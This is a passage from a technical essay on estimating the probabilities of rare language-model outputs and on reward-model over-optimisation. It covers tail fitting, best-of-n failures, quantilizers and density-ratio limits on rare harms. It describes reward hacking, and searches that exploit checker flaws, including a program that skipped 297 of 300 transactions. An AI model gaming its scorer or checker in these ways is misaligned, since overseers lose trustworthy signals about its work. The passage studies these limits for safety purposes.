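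The distribution's shape is harder to check, because a sample of 5,000 from a normal distribution rarely includes anything more than four standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one answer in a million belongs to a separate group with scores centred 20 standard deviations above the mean. The true count for a score at that centre is about 2 million, but a normal curve gives about 10^88. The sample would miss the group 99.5% of the time. The fitted curve can also give too low a count. If the score has a ceiling below s, no independent sample can reach s, but the curve still gives a finite count.

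Finance offers well-known examples of misplaced trust in the normal curve. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that partners in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management called its 1998 collapse a ten-standard-deviation event. Such an event has a probability of one in 10^23 under a normal distribution, but one in 203 under a power law with an even heavier tail than the one in the table. Anyone who had given the power law even a tiny chance should therefore have abandoned the normal curve after the loss. In 2007 bankers spoke of losses of 25 standard deviations, which *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (2011) calculates would occur once in 10^135 years under a normal distribution.

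That argument doesn't carry over to a search's result. The hedge fund's loss was a draw from the distribution in question, so it was evidence about the tail. A search doesn't draw its result from the base distribution, so a high score is no evidence that the base distribution has a heavy tail; only samples from that distribution can show this.

Particle physicists require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) reports that statisticians are sceptical of even this threshold, because few real quantities follow a standard distribution that far from the mean. The author thinks counts of particle events may be an exception, but that the other uncertainties in an experiment are not.

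Hartmann's protein calculations show how wrong a well-fitted curve can be in the far tail. Earlier researchers had fitted ordinary samples with a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-shaped curve whose upper tail is exponential, and the fit was good where samples were common. Hartmann measured the tail down to probabilities of 10^(−40) and found that high scores were rarer than the curve predicted, because a long match can't start near the end of a sequence. For sequences of 40 letters, his corrected formula gives a probability of 10^(−40) at a score where the original fit gives about 10^(−29). For sequences of 400 letters, the same comparison shows only about a 50-fold difference. Wolfsheimer, Burghardt and Hartmann (2007), in *Local sequence alignments statistics*, found similar deviations under many other scoring rules.

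### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods against known probabilities. The methods estimated how often a small model with one, two or four layers would make a particular token its top choice when given random inputs. Wu and Hilton found the true probabilities by running each model 4.3 billion times on each type of input, and kept tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

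The best methods searched for inputs that produced the token and then corrected for the bias this introduced. The next best method split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs as if they were independent. The worst method fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the leading token's score, and it was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

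Many of the raw estimates were zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which isn't possible when those probabilities are unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without this adjustment and added a form of multilevel splitting. The input searches often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates were closer to the true probabilities on average but varied more.

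Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's activations instead of to text, and draw replacements from a distribution fitted to those activations. Some of their estimates were far too low, which they traced to the fitted distribution having the wrong tails. They found that longer walks did not fix this, since the replacements were already fresh draws from that distribution.

A good theory of how a program works can give a count even when no search could find an example to confirm it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a 256-bit scrambling of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives one chosen hash, but if the output is treated as random, the probability of that hash is about 2^(−256), or 10^(−77).

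All these tests concern a single token, whereas an equivalent count for a search usually concerns whole answers. Dorman and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes 100-token passages that are very hard to read. Using biased walks, they measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary samples could show, while generating about the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the walks changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so the researchers trust these estimates only to about the right order of magnitude. The distribution was far from normal. Many of the hardest passages were strings such as "rururu" rather than sophisticated prose, and the model gave these strings a fairly high probability, which nobody would have predicted from typical stories.

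### Forecasts from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from hundreds of prompts to tens of thousands. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a Claude model would do something undesirable, such as give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They transformed these probabilities in a way that should make the tail straight, then fitted a straight line to the ten highest values. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the transformed values.

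One of their forecasts is close to a rarity-matched count in which the samples are prompts and each prompt's score is its probability of causing the behaviour. If one prompt in 50,000 scores above some threshold, the count for that threshold is 50,000. The table converts the forecasts' average logarithmic errors into factors.

| What they forecast | Error of the tail fit | Error of the normal fit |
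|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, dangerous substances | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, misaligned actions | 11-fold | 13,000-fold |

Over a range of at most three orders of magnitude, the normal fit put too few prompts in the far tail, so the counts it implied were typically thousands of times too high. A tail fit using the ten highest values worked much better, although those values depend heavily on which prompts are in the sample. In the first row, the tail fit was within a factor of ten of the true count 72% of the time.

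Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, predict the average reward of best-of-N from far fewer than N samples by fitting a normal curve only to the upper tail. They take the top 10% of the samples, find the normal distribution that would have that tail, and calculate the average maximum of N draws from it. In two examples with 5,000 rewards each, a normal curve fitted to the top 20% had R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for one fitted to all the rewards.

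If the tail is exactly normal, they prove that the error in the predicted reward is at most about √(ln N/m) for m samples, up to a constant and a term that soon vanishes. This bound grows very slowly with N, but a small error in the reward can cause a large error in the count. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation changes the count by about 40% near N = 1,000, and by a factor of more than seven when the reward is 20 standard deviations above the mean.

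Their main experiments use the predictions to choose which partial answers to continue, with budgets of up to 1,000 samples. At a budget of 500, choosing by the predicted maximum gave a total reward of 91.2 on 30 competition problems, compared with 61.5 for choosing by the average reward. The predictions were evidently good enough to rank partial answers, which is easier than getting the number of samples right. These experiments don't measure the error in that number.

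This evidence covers counts far smaller than those that writers attach to long searches. The rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's test had a probability of about one in 10^9. The density-ratio limit for 32 blocks with six candidates each was 8 × 10^24, about 16 orders of magnitude beyond that test, and Dawkins's phrase is 31 orders beyond it. A normal curve fitted to 5,000 rewards is supported by data only to about one in 5,000.

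Ordinary sampling can't check estimates of probabilities this small, but some tiny probabilities are known exactly. Two random sequences of 20 letters from a four-letter alphabet are identical with probability 0.25^20, or 9.09 × 10^(−13). Hartmann's method gave 9.13 × 10^(−13), which is within its margin of error. The probability that a language model writes a particular string is just as easy to calculate. An experimenter could pick a string with a probability of 10^(−40), give partial credit for each matching token, and see whether multilevel splitting estimates that probability correctly.

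## Reward models pushed too far: whether equal counts mean equal risk

Even if we knew a search's equivalent count exactly, we couldn't assume that a high score means a good answer. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a search that raises the score far enough may produce answers that people like less. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised the proxy score and tracked the gold score.

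The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

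The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 6 nats (n of about 1,100) and the formula holds that far, the answer the reward model picks from 70 billion would be no better than a single sample. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again.

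A KL-matched count therefore overstates how hard reinforcement learning has pushed the proxy, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. Within one method, however, models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n gave more similar results when compared at the same proxy score, but differences remained. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n, but it later peaked higher. So when two methods have the same score-matched count, either one can have the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the scorer.

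### The same n with different scorers

Equal counts don't mean equal risk even when both searches are best-of-n. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues used four reward models to choose the best of 8,192 answers written by Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to school mathematics problems. The last column shows a more cautious selection method, described below.

| Reward model | Lift in accuracy, best of 8,192 | Lift in accuracy, cautious selection |
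|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Llama (3 billion) | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| ARMO (7 billion) | 13.1% | 12.4% |

The decline can also start much earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested OASST with a small Llama model. Accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

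Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain such declines as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. Best-of-n then improves at first, because correct answers usually score higher. Later it gets worse, because the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

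n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If the means are 1.5 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, the turning point is about 90. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it is about 66 million. Predicting the turning point therefore requires knowing the spread of the scores very precisely.

As n grows, the average true reward can change direction more than once. Suppose answers are good only if their proxy scores fall between the 90th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01%. A single sample is good 9% of the time, the best of 25 is good 71% of the time, the best of 500 only 6%, and the best of 100,000 almost always. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once, which would make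 the turning point easier to find. The example shows that the theorem is too broad as stated, but it does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that assumption, tests at small n can't show what happens at large n.

### Limiting over-optimisation

One remedy is to select less greedily. *Soft best-of-n* picks at random among the n samples, with higher-scoring ones more likely. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a proxy that was wrong only about the top-scoring answers. Even when these were just the top 5%, a well-tuned version gained about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Tuning it requires some true ratings.

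Yu, Wu and Block lower the scores of unusual answers instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and subtract a penalty where its predictions are poor. With the penalty, accuracy on school mathematics at n = 512 was 81.1%, close to its peak of 82.6%. On the hard reasoning tasks, accuracy at n = 512 was 22.1% with the penalty alone but 11.0% with the reward model and the penalty together, so the reward model was evidently making the choice of answers worse.

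Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to n having two effects. A larger n finds better answers, but it also makes rare answers with mistakenly high scores more likely to be selected. In the worst case, the loss grows in proportion to √n times the reward model's typical error. Their cautious method controls the two effects separately. It samples answers with a probability that rises only linearly with their scores above a threshold, so each answer's density ratio stays below about R/β, where R is the highest possible score and β sets the degree of caution. The more familiar KL-divergence penalty allows ratios of up to about e^(R/β). If R/β is 20, the limit is about 20 for the cautious method and 485 million for the KL penalty. Drawing more samples can't push the cautious method below a guaranteed level of performance.

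Other methods depend on the task or the prompt. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) chooses by score only among answers that appear often in the samples. This suits short final answers better than long texts, which almost never repeat. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the upper tail of the reward distribution is for each prompt and selects more cautiously when it is heavy.

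Developers can also improve the proxy during optimisation by retraining it on fresh answers. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times in all would add β·d·ln k to the gold score in reinforcement learning, if α and β stay the same.

### A ceiling on rare harms

Best-of-n makes any class of outputs at most n times more likely, whatever the reward model scores highly, so it limits how common rare harms can become. If one in a billion of the base model's answers is harmful in some way, at most one in a million best-of-1,000 answers will be. If the reward model's score is unrelated to the harm, the rate stays at one in a billion.

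The ceiling is useful only for rare harms. If a model gets one school mathematics problem in five wrong, multiplying its error rate by 512 gives a number far above 1, so the ceiling allows any error rate. Accuracy can therefore fall in the experiments above without breaking the ceiling.

Someone also has to measure the base rate, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion harmless samples. Even then, a service that gives a million best-of-1,000 answers a day might cause harm once a day.

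The AI researcher Jessica Taylor built the same kind of limit into a proposed type of agent, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the problem with a system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market and which doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer doesn't look for the highest-scoring action. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other output gets a probability of zero. If π(y) is the base probability of an output y, and c(y) is a cost that is never negative, the expected cost is

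(1/q) × (sum of π(y)·c(y) over the top fraction).

Extending the sum to all outputs can only increase it, so the expected cost is at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution. The earlier search that always returned a random sample from the top millionth was a quantilizer with q = 10^(−6).

We can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N samples and picking one of the top k at random. Each copy of an output among the samples has at most a 1/k chance of being picked, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Picking from the top 100 of 100,000 samples therefore has the same limit as best-of-1,000. But the output it picks ranks higher on average, with about 1/2,000 of the base distribution above it, compared with about 1/1,000 for best-of-1,000. A developer can keep adding samples without raising the limit, as long as k grows in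 proportion.

### Why the ceiling doesn't transfer

A sequential search can match best-of-1,000 on score without sharing its limit on risk, which is that no answer becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Suppose harmful answers have a base rate of one in a billion and all score in the top thousandth. A quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth would return a harmful answer about once in a million draws. A search that does the same 99% of the time, but otherwise returns a harmful answer, would do so about once in a hundred.

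| | Samples needed, on average, to reach the top thousandth | KL-matched count | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | 1,000 | about 2,700 | one in a million |
| Search that favours harmful answers | 1,000 | about 2,950 | one in 100 |

The second search is 10,000 times as dangerous, but its KL-matched count is only 9% higher. KL divergence averages over outputs, so a very large density ratio that applies only 1% of the time barely affects it. A search that returned an ordinary base sample 99% of the time and a harmful answer otherwise would have a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, less than that of best-of-two sampling.

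A limit on KL divergence is therefore weak protection against rare disasters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-n avoids a severe form of reward hacking that can occur in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

A sequential search can be more likely than independent sampling to produce a rare harm because it can reach it in stages. Suppose that exploiting a flaw in a checker takes three changes to a program, and the base model makes each with probability one in 1,000. A single sample has about a one in a billion chance of containing all three. If each change raises the score, a search that keeps its gains needs about 3,000 tries, while the best of 3,000 independent samples contains the exploit with probability at most three in a million. AdaEvolve's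 program that left out 297 of 300 transactions shows that evolutionary searches do find flaws in checkers, but it doesn't show how many stages the search took to find this one.

The ceiling on density ratios holds only for samples from a fixed distribution, so changing the prompt also weakens it. In the earlier example of 100 equally common writing styles, based on *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, a changed prompt makes any particular answer at most 100 times likelier on the next try. A thousand tries could then raise the probability of a harm from one in a billion to one in 10,000, instead of one in a million. Real models may not behave like a fixed mixture of styles, and a prompt that contains a nearly finished exploit could raise the probability much more.

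Some sequential searches have a useful limit on how much likelier they can make any answer. Choosing the best of ten blocks at each of three steps makes an answer at most 1,000 times likelier, the same guarantee as best-of-1,000. With 32 blocks and six candidates for each, the density-ratio limit is about 8 × 10^24, which is too high to guarantee that even a one-in-a-billion harm stays unlikely. The harm may still be unlikely, because nearly all of the selection may go towards something else.

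A measure that Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use to control reward hacking also gives a bound for searches with no strict ceiling. Choose a limit M and add up the probability by which the search exceeds M times the base probability of each output. Call this total the excess. If a harm has base rate h, its probability under the search is at most

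M × h + excess.

In the table's second search, with M = 1,000, the excess and the chance of harm are both almost exactly 1%. Best-of-1,000 has no excess. Calculating the excess requires the probability of each output under the search, which is rarely available for evolutionary programs.

### Whether a huge count is a warning

At a count of 10^40, the best-of-n ceiling would allow a one-in-a-billion harm to become certain. A count that large suggests that the search has gone far beyond the outcomes on which anyone checked the score.

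Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They compare a robot that acts at random, which probably falls over and does little damage, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward and might rearrange the world to get it. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they describe catastrophe as undoing the benefits of past human activity.

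Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons between answers, a policy with KL divergence K can raise the average true reward by at most

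σ·√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data term is 13.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 1.6 million samples. Beyond that, the limit on the true gain stays at about 5.2σ. With a perfect score, the best of 10^40 would gain more than 13σ, and matching that in this model would take more than 10^38 comparisons.

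In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the predicted dependence on data and KL divergence fitted the results with R² values of 97% to 99%. But this prediction assumes that learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others. A scorer that has learned a general rule can do far better. For example, a rule that counts correct letters scores all 27^28 of Dawkins's possible phrases correctly.

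A huge count may also come from ordinary good work. If a base model solves each of 1,000 exercises with probability one half, it writes a completely correct answer key about once in 10^301 tries. Someone who checked each answer separately would need only about 2,000 tries, and the result would be harmless. Dawkins's line and Yudkowsky's car also have huge counts and are just as harmless.

I think the risk depends mainly on what share of the high-scoring outputs are harmful. Suppose one in 10^40 outputs from the base model reaches a given score, and the search picks among those outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. If the harmful ones have a total base probability of 10^(−41), the chance of harm is 10%. If their total is 10^(−60), the chance is negligible, even though the equivalent best-of-n count is still 10^40. A real search may not preserve the base proportions, so its risk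 also depends on which outputs it can reach most easily.

Gao and colleagues' analysis of noisy scores shows that even a huge count can reflect a large real gain. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, half of any increase in the score is an increase in true quality, however high the score. For a result with a rarity-matched count of 10^40, expected true quality would be about 9.4 standard deviations above the mean. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score, their measure of true quality, fall, so their proxy reward models must have had errors of another kind.

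If the errors instead follow the power law from the earlier table, a score of 20 standard deviations is almost certainly due to error. An error that large occurs about once in 38,000 samples, but quality that high occurs only about once in 3.6 × 10^88. The winning answer would probably be close to average in quality, even though its rarity-matched count is only about 38,000. Treating small counts as safe and huge ones as dangerous would therefore be wrong in both cases. Rating the winning answers with a scorer that the search never used would show whether their high scores reflect quality or error.
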